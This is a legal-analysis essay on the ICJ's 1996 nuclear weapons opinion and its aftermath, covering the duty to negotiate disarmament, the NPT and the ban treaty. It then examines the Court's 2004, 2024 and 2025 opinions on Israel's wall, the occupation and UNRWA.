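Britain's example of a low-yield weapon used against warships is a good test of the Court's reasoning. Suppose Corvane, an invented island state with a handful of such weapons, faces an invasion fleet from a much larger nuclear power. The invader has announced that it will abolish Corvane and drive out its people. Corvane's aircraft and conventional missiles have failed to stop the fleet, which is now 200 kilometres offshore. Corvane fires one small nuclear warhead at the fleet.

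The law of armed conflict determines whether the sailors' deaths would be arbitrary, so their right to life does not settle the case on its own. Nothing suggests genocide, since Corvane wants to sink a fleet, not destroy a people. Contamination of the sea counts against the strike but does not forbid it. If Corvane has joined Additional Protocol I without a reservation, it must also consider whether the damage would be widespread, long-term and severe.

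Under the Charter, Corvane is resisting an armed attack. Its strike is necessary if no other weapon can stop the landing, and proportionate if it does no more than stop it. Corvane must consider that the invader may reply with a larger weapon. It must also report the strike to the Security Council. If the strike is lawful, warning the fleet beforehand would also have been lawful.

No general treaty or custom bans the warhead as such, and its main effects are blast and heat rather than poison. The strike would still break a specific promise if the fleet belonged to a non-nuclear member of the NPT acting alone and Corvane had given the same assurance as the five nuclear powers. Here the attacker has nuclear weapons, so that promise does not apply.

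The fleet is a military target under humanitarian law, and Corvane can aim at it. Assume that no fishing boats or passenger ships are nearby and that the wind carries the fallout over empty ocean, so no neutral country is harmed. Many sailors will suffer burns and radiation sickness. Their suffering is unnecessary only if Corvane had another way to stop the fleet, and by assumption it did not.

On these facts, the strike seems to pass both tests in paragraph 42. Schwebel would probably call it lawful, since he thought a nuclear depth charge used on a submarine about to launch nuclear missiles might well be lawful. Guillaume would agree. Higgins's reasoning supports the same conclusion, if the facts are as certain as the example makes them. Weeramantry and Koroma would still call the strike unlawful. Corvane's lawyers would learn from 2E itself that such strikes are generally illegal and that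 the Court cannot say whether this one is.

Suppose the wind changes and fallout kills thousands of people in a crowded port in a neutral country. If Corvane's commanders expected this, the civilian deaths may well be excessive even when weighed against the survival of the state, and the harm to a neutral country is a further objection. If the deaths are excessive, the strike fails the humanitarian test and is unlawful under paragraph 42. Yet Corvane still faces destruction, so under paragraph 97 the Court cannot reach a conclusion. Guillaume's "absolute defence" would seem to protect Corvane here too, while Bedjaoui would say that Corvane had broken a rule that binds even a state facing destruction.

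## 1996 to 2026: what became of the duty to negotiate disarmament

In finding 2F, the judges declared unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks to a conclusion, although they had divided evenly over the use of nuclear weapons. The finding went beyond the General Assembly's question, which covered only the threat or use of the weapons, but the Assembly has repeated it in a resolution every year since.

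### A promise to negotiate or a promise to agree

The duty comes from Article VI of the NPT, the 1968 treaty that recognises five nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Every party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces.

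Lawyers distinguish duties of conduct from duties of result. A doctor owes a patient competent treatment but not a cure, whereas a builder who has promised a house must deliver it. Article VI reads like a duty of conduct, because the parties promised to pursue negotiations but did not expressly promise to finish them. In 1931 the Permanent Court advised, in a dispute over a railway between Lithuania and Poland, that a duty to negotiate does not imply a duty to reach agreement.

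In paragraph 99 of its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice held that Article VI is more than "a mere obligation of conduct" and requires states to achieve "a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, by negotiating in good faith.

The Court gave little reasoning for this step. In the next four paragraphs it cited the number of NPT members, Assembly resolutions going back to 1946, the general principle of good faith, and a Security Council resolution of 1995. These show that states had often called for disarmament and for talks about it, but not why a promise to pursue talks includes a promise to complete them.

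The best argument for the Court's reading rests on good faith. In 1969, in a case about the North Sea, the Court held that negotiations are not meaningful if a party insists on its own position without considering any change. A government that attends disarmament talks but has decided never to disarm would fail that test. The United States accepted part of this in November 1996, when the Assembly's disarmament committee debated the opinion. According to the United Nations' *First Committee 22nd Meeting* (1996), the American delegate argued that the words about a conclusion did not seem to change the duty, since negotiating in good faith "inherently involves seeking a successful conclusion".

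But a duty to seek a conclusion is weaker than a duty to reach one. States that try honestly for thirty years and fail have met a duty of conduct but broken a duty of result. A strict duty of result would also be odd, because no state can conclude a treaty by itself. France could hardly be in breach merely because Russia had refused to sign. The Court also set no deadline. The most workable reading is probably that states must keep trying until they reach an agreement, and that even decades of failed talks don't discharge the duty.

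The Court also dropped general and complete disarmament from finding 2F. In Article VI, "strict and effective international control" applies to the treaty on general disarmament, but in 2F it applies to nuclear disarmament. The United States and the United Kingdom complained in the committee that the follow-up resolution quoted Article VI selectively. The United States thought the omission would appear to relieve states without nuclear weapons of any responsibility for disarmament. The disputed paragraph repeated finding 2F, so the complaint was partly about the Court's own wording.

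### Who owes the duty

The judges did not say in finding 2F which states owe the duty, but in paragraph 100 they wrote that it "formally concerns" the NPT's members, then 182 states. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so four of the nine nuclear-armed states now regard themselves as outside the treaty.

The Court added that virtually all states had taken part when the General Assembly unanimously adopted resolutions on nuclear disarmament, and that realistic disarmament needs the cooperation of all states. It seemed to be starting an argument that the duty is also customary law and therefore binds states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it did not complete that argument. It ended by calling disarmament "an objective of vital importance" to the whole international community, which does not necessarily make disarmament a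 legal obligation.

President Bedjaoui argued in his declaration that fifty years of formal unanimity had probably given the duty to negotiate disarmament customary status. Vice-President Schwebel thought the Court's finding on the duty, paragraph 2F, was obvious if it covered only NPT members and dubious if it covered anyone else, since no participant had argued for the wider duty. Both voted for it. As with the tied finding on the use of nuclear weapons, the judges could agree on the wording partly because it left a disagreement open.

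Later events have not settled whether the duty to negotiate is customary law. India and Pakistan voted in November 1996 for the paragraph repeating 2F, while Israel abstained. Supporters of a customary duty can cite the two votes as evidence of *opinio juris*. But both countries tested nuclear weapons eighteen months later, and a vote for disarmament in general is weak evidence that a government thinks the law already requires it to negotiate. The Marshall Islands sued India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom over the duty in 2014, but the Court found in 2016 that it lacked jurisdiction. The customary argument is plausible, but the Court has never adopted it.

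### An answer nobody had requested

Schwebel also wanted lawyers to treat 2F as dictum, a remark that carries less authority because the judges do not need it for their decision. Oda complained more generally that the Court's conclusions were not "substantive or substantial answers" to what the Assembly had wanted to ask.

The Court defended the passage as "one further aspect of the question", seen in a broader context. It reasoned that continuing disagreement over the legal status of such deadly weapons would damage international law, and that complete disarmament appeared to be the best way to end the disagreement. This explains why disarmament is desirable, but not why a duty to negotiate belongs in an answer about whether a state may use the weapons.

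New Zealand had emphasised the duty to negotiate in its presentation to the Court, but the Assembly's question gave other governments no notice that they needed to discuss how far Article VI went. This lack of notice is a better criticism of 2F than the label "dictum", because an advisory opinion gets much of its authority from the care with which judges test competing arguments. The label helps to separate the binding part of a judgment from the rest in a lawsuit, but none of the 1996 opinion was binding. The judges also put 2F among their formal conclusions and voted on it separately.

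The nuclear powers had objected to the Assembly's request, but the request contained nothing about disarmament talks for them to object to. A government that opposes a request cannot rely on its wording to limit what the Court will discuss.

### The Assembly's yearly resolution

Malaysia introduced the first follow-up resolution in November 1996. According to the United Nations (1996) library's summary, the resolution underlined finding 2F and called on all states to fulfil the duty "immediately" by starting talks in 1997 on a nuclear weapons convention. The convention would ban the weapons and provide for their elimination. The Court had not set a date, chosen a forum or required a single treaty, so the sponsors were adding a political programme to its finding.

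The Assembly voted separately on the two steps (United Nations press release, 1996). Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* gives the votes on the most recent version for which there are full figures.

| Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996: paragraph repeating finding 2F | 139 | 7 | 20 |
| 1996: paragraph calling for talks in 1997 | 110 | 27 | 29 |
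| 1996: whole resolution | 115 | 22 | 32 |
| 2025: paragraph on the 2017 ban treaty | 104 | 40 | 16 |
| 2025: whole resolution | 127 | 35 | 16 |

In 1996, many governments accepted the Court's finding but not the conclusions that the resolution's sponsors drew from it. Germany told the committee it fully shared the conclusion in 2F, then voted against the resolution. Japan also supported the finding but abstained because it thought a treaty to stop the production of nuclear explosive material was a more realistic next step. Iceland said the text used the opinion selectively to serve an arms control programme that the opinion did not contain.

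The resolution had twelve more supporters and thirteen more opponents in 2025 than in 1996. NATO's growth probably explains some of the added opposition, because new members joined an alliance that relies on nuclear deterrence. Some votes have also shifted toward support. Austria abstained in 1996, saying that other steps had to come before a convention, but the United Nations' *Follow-up to the advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2024) lists it among the sponsors.

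For almost thirty years, resolutions have repeated the Court's statement of the duty to negotiate disarmament, but they have not produced the negotiations they call for. A majority also cannot easily turn the sponsors' programme into customary international law by repeating it, when most nuclear-armed states keep voting against it or abstaining.

### The model convention and the NPT conferences

Lawyers, scientists and doctors drafted a model nuclear weapons convention in 1997 to show that states had something feasible to negotiate. Costa Rica circulated it at the UN, and Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted a revised version ten years later. Under the model, states would take their weapons off alert, remove them from deployment, separate the warheads from the missiles, disable the warheads and finally put the nuclear material under international control. A new agency would verify each stage.

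The model showed what a disarmament treaty could contain, which addressed the complaint that nobody knew. But the nuclear powers objected mainly to negotiating such a treaty at all, and the model could not resolve that objection. The United States had told the Assembly in 1996 that a large forum was unsuited to such complex negotiations and that talks with Russia were more likely to succeed.

The NPT's members review their treaty about every five years, and in 2000 they agreed on thirteen practical steps toward disarmament. These included an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to accomplish the total elimination of their arsenals. The undertaking was closer to a promised result than anything in Article VI, and it came from the states that owned most of the weapons. It resembles the Court's reading of Article VI, but the non-nuclear members already knew the article was vague, and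 they had been bargaining for a stronger commitment since they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

The 2010 conference reaffirmed the undertaking and noted the UN Secretary-General's proposal that states consider negotiating a nuclear weapons convention. It also expressed "deep concern" at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons and reaffirmed that states must always comply with humanitarian law. The Court had held in 1996 that this law applied to nuclear weapons. Diplomats who wanted a ban took up the language about consequences, which led to a different kind of campaign.

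### How much the ban treaty owes to the opinion

Norway hosted the first conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013, and Mexico and Austria held two more in 2014. Experts presented evidence on blast, fallout, accidents and the limits of medical help. The Oslo conference concluded that no state or international body could adequately deal with the immediate emergency after a nuclear explosion. The World Health Assembly had used much the same argument in its unsuccessful request to the Court in 1993. Twenty years later, the argument helped persuade governments to write a treaty.

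At the end of the Vienna conference in December 2014, Austria pledged to help "fill the legal gap" in the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons, and more than a hundred states later joined the pledge. On 27 October 2016 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted to hold treaty negotiations the following year. IPPNW's *UN votes to negotiate nuclear weapons ban* (2026) describes campaigners in New York dividing the delegations by region and alphabet, then asking diplomats one by one for their votes.

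States adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) on 7 July 2017, and it came into force in January 2021. Its members may not develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The first draft did not expressly ban threats. Some negotiators thought the UN Charter already dealt with them, but others insisted on an express ban, and it went into the final text.

The drafters gave their reasons in the treaty's preamble. They cited the catastrophic consequences of any use of nuclear weapons, the risk of accident or miscalculation, the suffering of survivors of the bombings and tests, the disproportionate harm to indigenous peoples, and the slow pace of disarmament.

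The drafters took mainly legal language from the Court. One paragraph of the preamble repeats finding 2F without naming the Court. In another, they adapted the first half of finding 2E, but wrote that "any use" of nuclear weapons would be contrary to the law of armed conflict, whereas the Court had written that it would "generally" be. They thus used the opinion selectively, leaving out the doubt that had divided the judges.

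The physicians' organisation IPPNW makes a stronger claim in *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026). A campaigner writes there that the Court's finding that there was no comprehensive ban, together with the duty in Article VI, led to the 2016 resolution, and through it to the treaty. On this view, the opinion exposed a gap and the duty to negotiate required states to fill it.

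The dates make that hard to accept as a full explanation. Campaigners already knew about the gap when they launched the World Court Project in 1992, and Article VI was older still. For twenty years after the opinion, the Assembly called for talks on a convention without getting any. Between 2010 and 2016, supporters gained a humanitarian argument, saw another NPT conference fail and decided to write a treaty without waiting for the nuclear powers, whose participation the model convention had assumed.

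There is better evidence for a smaller effect, which is that the opinion gave governments seeking disarmament an argument the nuclear powers could not dismiss as a campaigners' slogan. In 1996 Ireland told the disarmament committee that the unanimous finding gave "important and authoritative impetus" to negotiations, and that it was voting for the follow-up resolution partly to take advantage of the moment. Twenty years later Ireland and Austria were among the six states that led the resolution opening the TPNW talks. The opinion probably made the treaty easier to defend, but states might well have written a similar one without it.

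### What the nuclear-armed states did

The five nuclear powers interpreted the opinion differently in 1996. France told the committee that the Court had shown nuclear use could be lawful in exceptional cases of self-defence, and that French deterrence was therefore "fully compatible" with the opinion. Russia complained that the follow-up resolution did not mention that the Court had found no law prohibiting the weapons. Both overstated their case, since the Court had found nuclear use generally unlawful and had reached no conclusion about extreme cases of self-defence. Britain more accurately noted that the Court had been unable to give a definitive answer. China was the only one of the five to vote for the resolution, but it said the opinion was not itself a solution.

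Some later doctrines of nuclear-armed states resemble the Court's language. Britain has said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence", including the defence of NATO allies, and a 2006 government white paper cited the opinion as rejecting the argument that such use would necessarily be unlawful. Russia's 2010 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the state's "very existence". American guidance in 2013 required nuclear plans to respect the rules on distinction and proportionality.

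Britain's wording is close enough to the opinion's to suggest that its lawyers had the opinion in mind, but it describes a policy that Britain had already defended before the Court. Governments could also change such wording when their strategy changed. In November 2024 Russia widened its doctrine to cover conventional attacks that create a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity, a looser condition than a threat to its existence.

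The nine nuclear-armed states now have roughly 12,000 warheads, less than half the 1996 total. Most of the reduction came from the United States and Russia, which retired and dismantled Cold War weapons. These cuts are real disarmament, and they support the American argument that bilateral talks could achieve more than a conference of the whole UN. But China's arsenal has grown quickly, and Britain, which had planned to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads, raised the ceiling to 260 in 2021.

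The bilateral negotiations have also fared badly. In 1996 the United States promised to discuss deeper cuts as soon as Russia ratified START II, which the two had signed in 1993. Russia ratified it in 2000, with conditions, but it never came into force. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

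A treaty's expiry does not by itself prove bad faith, because two governments can negotiate honestly and fail. The absence of wider talks is harder to defend. No nuclear-armed state took part in negotiating the TPNW. These states were entitled to dislike its terms, but the five recognised powers have not proposed their own talks on eliminating the weapons. In 2018 the five jointly rejected the TPNW and denied that it could contribute to customary law. If finding 2F is correct, their best defence is that bilateral cuts were steps towards the required result, and that defence weakened when New START ended.

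### The thirtieth anniversary

The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The conference's president withheld an eight-page draft because he saw no consensus, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on a sentence that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The 2022 conference had failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and the 2015 one over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

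None of these disputes was mainly about the meaning of Article VI, so a clearer opinion in 1996 would probably not have saved the conferences. Their failure still matters for finding 2F because the NPT has no court or inspectorate for its disarmament clause, and the conferences are where its members formally ask the nuclear powers to account for their progress.

The TPNW's members held their own first review conference in New York, ending on 4 December 2026. According to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), they adopted a declaration condemning "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". They also called on all other states to join. They agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but postponed a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The members can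 provide that help themselves, but they cannot conclude the disarmament talks that 2F requires while every nuclear-armed state stays outside the treaty.

The Assembly has not asked the Court about nuclear weapons again, although in 2009 the lawyers' association that had helped to start the World Court Project proposed a request on what the duty to negotiate in good faith requires. In a second opinion, the Court could say whether the duty is customary, and whether a state meets it by reducing its arsenal while refusing talks on elimination. If the Assembly asked instead whether the five recognised nuclear powers had broken Article VI, their objection that they had not consented would be stronger than it was in 1994, because the Court would be judging the past conduct of particular states.

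## 2003 to 2026: three opinions on Israel and the Palestinian territories

The Assembly's question about nuclear weapons did not name a state, but its December 2003 question was about Israel's conduct, as were two later ones. Israel objected to all three requests about its conduct, but the Court answered each one, and all three opinions went against Israel.

| Opinion | What the Assembly asked | Main findings and votes |
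|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | The legal consequences of Israel's wall in occupied territory | The wall there is unlawful and must come down (14 to 1); other states must not recognise or assist the situation (13 to 2) |
| July 2024 | The consequences of Israel's policies, and their effect on the legal status of the occupation | Israel's presence is unlawful and must end as rapidly as possible (11 to 4); settlers must leave (14 to 1); other states must not recognise or assist the situation (12 to 3) |
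| October 2025 | Israel's obligations concerning the UN, other organisations and other states | Israel must ensure essential supplies (unanimous), accept UN relief (10 to 1) and respect UN immunities (10 to 1) |

Israel captured the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Gaza Strip in the 1967 war. Under humanitarian law, a state that controls foreign territory in this way is an occupying power and has duties towards the inhabitants. The Green Line, an armistice line from 1949, divides the West Bank from Israel.

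### Why Israel built the barrier

In July 2002, during a Palestinian uprising, Israel decided to build the West Bank barrier. According to the government's summary of its case, *ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2004), 37 attacks on buses and in malls and restaurants had killed 135 people and injured 721 in a single month. By January 2004 the government counted 916 dead in forty months. Israel called the barrier a fence because more than 95 per cent of it was wire, but the Court used the General Assembly's word, "wall".

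The *Written Statement of the Government of the State of Israel* (2004) described the fence as temporary, non-violent and defensive. The government promised to move it once the two sides had agreed a border, as it had moved earlier fences on its borders with Egypt, Jordan and Lebanon. It also complained that none of the twenty introductory paragraphs in the Assembly's resolution mentioned terrorism. As Israel's legal adviser was writing the covering letter, news came in that a bomb on a Jerusalem bus had killed ten people a few kilometres away.

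The legal problem was mainly the wall's route. Most of it ran inside the West Bank, and the plan at the time put about a sixth of that territory between the wall and the Green Line. The wall surrounded Qalqiliya, a city of 40,000 people, who could leave only through one checkpoint that closed at 7 p.m. The Court did not examine the parts of the wall inside Israel.

### A concern of the United Nations

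Israel argued that the wall was part of a wider dispute with the Palestinians, which both sides had agreed to settle by negotiation and which Israel had never agreed to put before the Court. Some governments that disliked the wall agreed. A British minister told the UK Parliament (2004) that building the wall on Palestinian territory was unlawful, but that the Court should decline to say so because the dispute was essentially bilateral and the necessary evidence was missing.

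The International Court of Justice replied that the wall concerned the UN as well as Israel and Palestine. The UN is responsible for international peace, and its responsibility for Palestine goes back to the League of Nations mandate and the General Assembly's 1947 partition plan. The Assembly had described its responsibility as "permanent" until the question of Palestine was resolved. The judges concluded that the request was about the UN's own work, so answering it would not get around the need for Israel's consent.

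The UN had been involved in the Palestinian question for much longer than in Western Sahara. But in 1975 the Court had also reassured Spain that its answer would not affect Spain's existing rights. It could not tell Israel the same in 2004, because it was about to say that Israel must take down the wall. Judge Higgins, who voted with the majority, objected in a separate opinion that the Court was revising its earlier test rather than applying it. In her view, the Assembly had wanted advice in 1975 on its own task of decolonisation, but in 2004 it wanted an opinion it could use in the dispute itself. Her objection seems right. Since 2004, a state whose dispute has been on the UN's agenda for decades has had little to gain from objecting that it did not consent.

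Israel also argued that the Assembly had no power to make the request. Article 12 of the Charter bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it, and the Council had endorsed the "Roadmap", an international plan for peace talks, nineteen days before the request. The judges answered that asking for an opinion is not a recommendation, and that the two bodies had for years dealt with the same conflicts in parallel. The Council had also failed to act on the wall, because a permanent member had vetoed a draft resolution in October 2003. That veto supported the request, because the Assembly was meeting under a procedure meant for cases in which a veto has blocked the Council.

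### Self-defence and necessity

The Court found that the wall's route included Israeli settlements, which are unlawful because the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids an occupying power to transfer its own civilians into occupied territory. The wall could also become permanent and amount to annexation, and it severely impeded the Palestinians' right to self-determination. It had deprived people of their land and cut them off from schools, clinics and wells.

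Israel had told the Assembly that the fence was an act of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter. The Court rejected this argument in one short paragraph, for two reasons. Article 51 covers an armed attack by one state against another, and Israel did not claim that a foreign state was behind the attacks. The threat also came from territory that Israel controlled, so the situation differed from the one the Security Council had in mind when it affirmed the right of self-defence after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

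Thomas Buergenthal, the American judge, disputed both reasons in the *Declaration of Judge Buergenthal*. He argued that Article 51 does not require the attacker to be a state, and that the Council had not required this in 2001 either. On control, he argued that if the Green Line separates Israel from the occupied territory, an attack that crosses it comes from outside Israel.

Buergenthal is more convincing on the first argument. Higgins also saw nothing in Article 51 that limits self-defence to attacks by states, and she thought it inconsistent to treat Palestine as enough of an international entity to take part in the hearings but not to be responsible for an attack. The Court's second reason is stronger, because an occupying power already has authority under the law of occupation to protect its security. But in that case the wall's legality depended less on Article 51 than on whether the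 chosen route was militarily necessary. Higgins doubted that Article 51 applied to building a wall, which is not a use of force.

The Court also considered necessity, which excuses a state for breaking a rule only if it has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. It was not convinced that building the wall along this route was Israel's only means of protection. It accepted that Israel had the right and the duty to protect its citizens by lawful means.

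### Judge Buergenthal and the missing facts

Buergenthal cast the only vote against answering. He accepted that the wall was causing "deplorable suffering" and was prepared to assume that a full enquiry might find some or all of the wall unlawful. But he objected that the Court had condemned the whole wall without examining the attacks, the terrain or the military purpose of each segment. The majority said it was "not convinced" that the route was necessary, but in his view it never explained why.

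The majority pointed to the Secretary-General's report, a large UN dossier that included reports by people who had visited the sites, and the security material attached to Israel's statement. Israel held much of the other information and had chosen not to argue the merits. In a lawsuit, that choice would count against it. Buergenthal answered that the Court had dispensed with Israel's consent because advisory proceedings have no parties, and a state that is not a party has no duty to produce evidence.

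Buergenthal's objection is serious, but it applies only to the finding on segments of the wall that protected Israel proper and ran a short way inside the West Bank. He agreed that the settlements were unlawful and that the segments built to protect them were therefore unlawful too, whatever the security situation, so military evidence could not have changed that part of the finding.

Nine days before the opinion, the Supreme Court of Israel ruled in *Beit Sourik* on some 40 kilometres of the fence west of Jerusalem, after a closer enquiry than the International Court of Justice made. As the Supreme Court recounts in *Mara'abe v. The Prime Minister of Israel*, the judges had sworn statements from the military commander and weighed each segment's security benefit against its harm to local people. They upheld some segments and rejected others. But they accepted that the army could build in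 the West Bank for security reasons, and the fence they were reviewing enclosed several settlements. The International Court of Justice had less evidence but addressed the question of the settlements more directly.

### From running an occupation to its legality

In December 2022 the Assembly asked a much larger question, about the consequences of Israel's prolonged occupation, settlement and annexation, and about how Israel's policies affected "the legal status of the occupation". In *Legal Consequences arising from the Policies and Practices of Israel* (2024), the Court voted fourteen to one to answer. It rejected the consent objection in three paragraphs, on much the same grounds as in 2004.

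Humanitarian law regulates how a state treats people in territory it occupies. Breaking those rules does not by itself make the occupation illegal, and the law sets no time limit on occupation. The judges therefore had to find the limit in the ban on acquiring territory by force and in the right of peoples to self-determination.

The Court first found that Israel had extended its own law over East Jerusalem and large parts of the West Bank, built settlements, taken land and water, and meant its control to be permanent. It held that this amounted to annexation, which no security concern can justify, and that it also denied the Palestinians self-determination. Because Israel was using its position as occupier to achieve these ends, the Court concluded that its continued presence was itself unlawful. Courts apply a similar principle when they remove a trustee who has been treating the trust's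 property as his own.

Four judges rejected this last step. In a joint opinion, Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu agreed that the settlements and the annexation were illegal and had to stop, but not that Israel must therefore withdraw its forces from everywhere. They thought Israel could reverse an unlawful annexation while keeping its army there for security reasons, and that the majority had given those reasons almost no attention. Since 1967 the Security Council, and later the Oslo agreements between Israel and the Palestinians, had tied withdrawal to peace and security arrangements. Vice-President Sebutinde, who dissented more broadly, would have declined to answer because she considered the question one-sided, the information inadequate and negotiation the agreed way forward.

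The joint opinion is most persuasive on Gaza. Israel removed its settlers from there in 2005, so the finding of annexation fits Gaza poorly, and the Court included Gaza mainly by treating the Palestinian territory as a single unit. The majority's argument is stronger in the West Bank, where the army protects the settlements and enforces the policies that the dissenters agreed were unlawful. The Court did not discuss how Israel could leave safely and said only that its presence must end "as rapidly as possible".

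### What the Court told other states

Some duties, called obligations *erga omnes* ("towards everyone"), are owed to all states, so every state has a legal interest in seeing them respected. The Court held in 2004 that these include the duty to respect self-determination and many duties under humanitarian law. It concluded that all states must not recognise the situation created by the wall or help to maintain it, and that the parties to the Fourth Geneva Convention must also ensure that Israel complies with humanitarian law.

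Judge Kooijmans of the Netherlands voted against this paragraph. He thought the duty of non-recognition had no real substance, because he could see what it means not to recognise a government or an annexation, but not a wall.

In 2024 the Court was more specific. It said that states dealing with Israel must distinguish between Israel's own territory and the territory it occupies. They must not conclude treaties in which Israel claims to act for the occupied territory, or enter into trade there that could entrench Israel's presence. They must also take steps to prevent trade and investment that help to maintain the situation. A customs officer or a finance ministry can apply instructions like these. But the Court did not order sanctions or an arms embargo, and it left governments to decide which kinds of trade help to maintain the situation.

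Like Israel, these states had not agreed to a judgment, but they could follow the opinion without Israel's cooperation by changing their own laws and licences.

### Aid, UNRWA and a claim of binding effect

In October 2024 Israel's parliament passed two laws against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The laws barred the agency from operating on territory that Israel regards as its own, including East Jerusalem, and barred Israeli officials from dealing with it. Israel accused the agency of employing members of Hamas, the armed group behind the attack of 7 October 2023, and a UN investigation had found that nine staff members might have taken part in that attack. Two months after the laws passed, the Assembly asked the Court what obligations Israel had towards the UN, other organisations and other states working in the territory. While the Court was considering the question, Israel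 stopped all supplies from entering Gaza for about eleven weeks in the spring of 2025.

In *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025), the Court held unanimously that Israel must ensure that the population of the occupied Palestinian territory has the essentials of life, including food, water, shelter, fuel and medical care. By ten votes to one, it held that Israel must also agree to relief from the UN, including UNRWA, and help to deliver it. That second duty follows from Article 59 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, under which an occupying power "shall agree to relief schemes" if the population is inadequately supplied. Israel may search consignments and check that they reach civilians, but it may not refuse all relief while people lack essential supplies.

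Israel replied that it could not be obliged to work with an agency that Hamas had infiltrated. The Court found that Israel had not substantiated its claim that a significant part of UNRWA's staff belonged to Hamas or similar groups. It also found that nobody could replace the agency at short notice. Buergenthal's old objection applies here too, because the judges were in effect asking a state with no duty to give evidence to prove its case. But Israel made the allegation, and could have supported it in the written statement it filed.

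According to *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Israel's Obligations* (2025), a note on the opinion's conclusions about UNRWA, the Court observed that the Assembly had asked it to identify Israel's obligations, not the consequences of breaking them. The Court therefore did not add a new list of duties for other states.

Some lawyers thought part of this opinion would bind Israel. Israel joined the 1946 convention on UN privileges without a reservation to section 30, the clause that makes an opinion decisive in a dispute between the UN and a member. The Court held that Israel must respect the immunity of UN premises, property and staff, which the convention covers. If section 30 applied, Israel had agreed in advance to accept the Court's answer, as Malaysia had.

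Judging by the Court's earlier cases, the 2025 opinion is probably not decisive under section 30. In the paragraph that put the question, which the ICJ (2024) reproduced in a press release, the Assembly cited the Charter and the Court's Statute but did not mention section 30. The Court had treated the request about Dumitru Mazilu as an ordinary one for that reason, whereas the request about Malaysia had expressly invoked section 30. Even if the 2025 opinion were decisive, section 30 would cover only the privileges and immunities, not the duties to let in food. The convention binds Israel either way. The UN could still make a new request under section 30, and in January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned Israel that he might take the dispute over UNRWA back to the Court.

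### What Israel did

Israel rejected all three opinions, and the wall is still there. *Movement and Access in the West Bank* (April 2026), a fact sheet by the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, gives the wall's planned length as 712 kilometres, with 64 per cent built and 85 per cent of the route inside the West Bank. More than 14,000 Palestinians with West Bank identity cards live between the wall and the Green Line. Farmers with land on the far side depend on about 62 gates to reach it, and most of the gates stay closed all year.

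The fence's route did change, and by later UN estimates the land it cut off shrank from about a sixth of the West Bank to about a tenth. But the changes followed rulings by Israel's own judges, one of which, *Beit Sourik*, came before the international opinion. In September 2005 the Supreme Court of Israel ordered the government to consider other routes at the settlement of Alfei Menashe, where the fence had enclosed several Palestinian villages. The judges respected the opinion as a statement of law but did not consider themselves bound by its conclusion about the fence, because they had different facts before them. They continued to rule on the fence segment by segment. The opinion may have made them more careful, but they were using the same test before it was issued.

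Prime Minister Ariel Sharon announced the idea of withdrawing settlers from Gaza months before the Court ruled, so Israel's withdrawal in 2005 was not a response to the opinion either.

Settlement building has increased, contrary to what the Court required. A report by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, cites counts by two Israeli organisations showing that plans for a record 63,311 housing units in the occupied territory moved forward in 2025. The Doha Institute's *How Israel is Reshaping the West Bank after 7 October* adds, from the same report, that the government approved 54 new settlements that year, the most in any year since 1967. Middle East Eye has reported plans for another wall, deep inside the West Bank, that would cut off communities in the northern Jordan Valley from the rest of the West Bank.

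The opinion of October 2025 also did not protect UNRWA. Israeli police entered the agency's compound in East Jerusalem that December, and Israeli crews demolished buildings there in January 2026. More aid reached Gaza in late 2025, but a ceasefire had taken effect on 10 October, twelve days before the Court issued its opinion.

### What others did

The Assembly responded quickly each time. In July 2004 it voted 150 to six, with ten abstentions, to demand that Israel comply, and it later set up a register that records claims for damage caused by the wall but does not pay them. In September 2024 it voted 124 to 14, with 43 abstentions, to demand that Israel leave the occupied territory within twelve months, but Israel did not withdraw by the deadline. The Assembly also asked states to stop importing settlement products, and to stop sending arms to Israel where they had reasonable grounds to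 suspect the arms might be used in the territory.

The 2024 opinion has had its clearest effect on trade with the settlements. Irish governments had long held that a national ban on this trade would break EU law. In October 2024 the government said that the opinion had changed the legal context, and in June 2025 it published a draft law. That month nine EU states cited the opinion when they asked the European Commission to consider ending trade with the settlements. Slovenia banned settlement goods in August 2025 and Spain did so in September. Norway's sovereign wealth fund had already sold its shares in the Israeli telecommunications company Bezeq, after its ethics council tightened its standards in light of the opinion. Settlement goods are a small part of Israel's exports, so the economic effect is slight. The Irish case is still strong evidence of the opinion's influence, because the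 government had resisted a ban until the Court issued the opinion, and then gave the opinion as a reason for acting.

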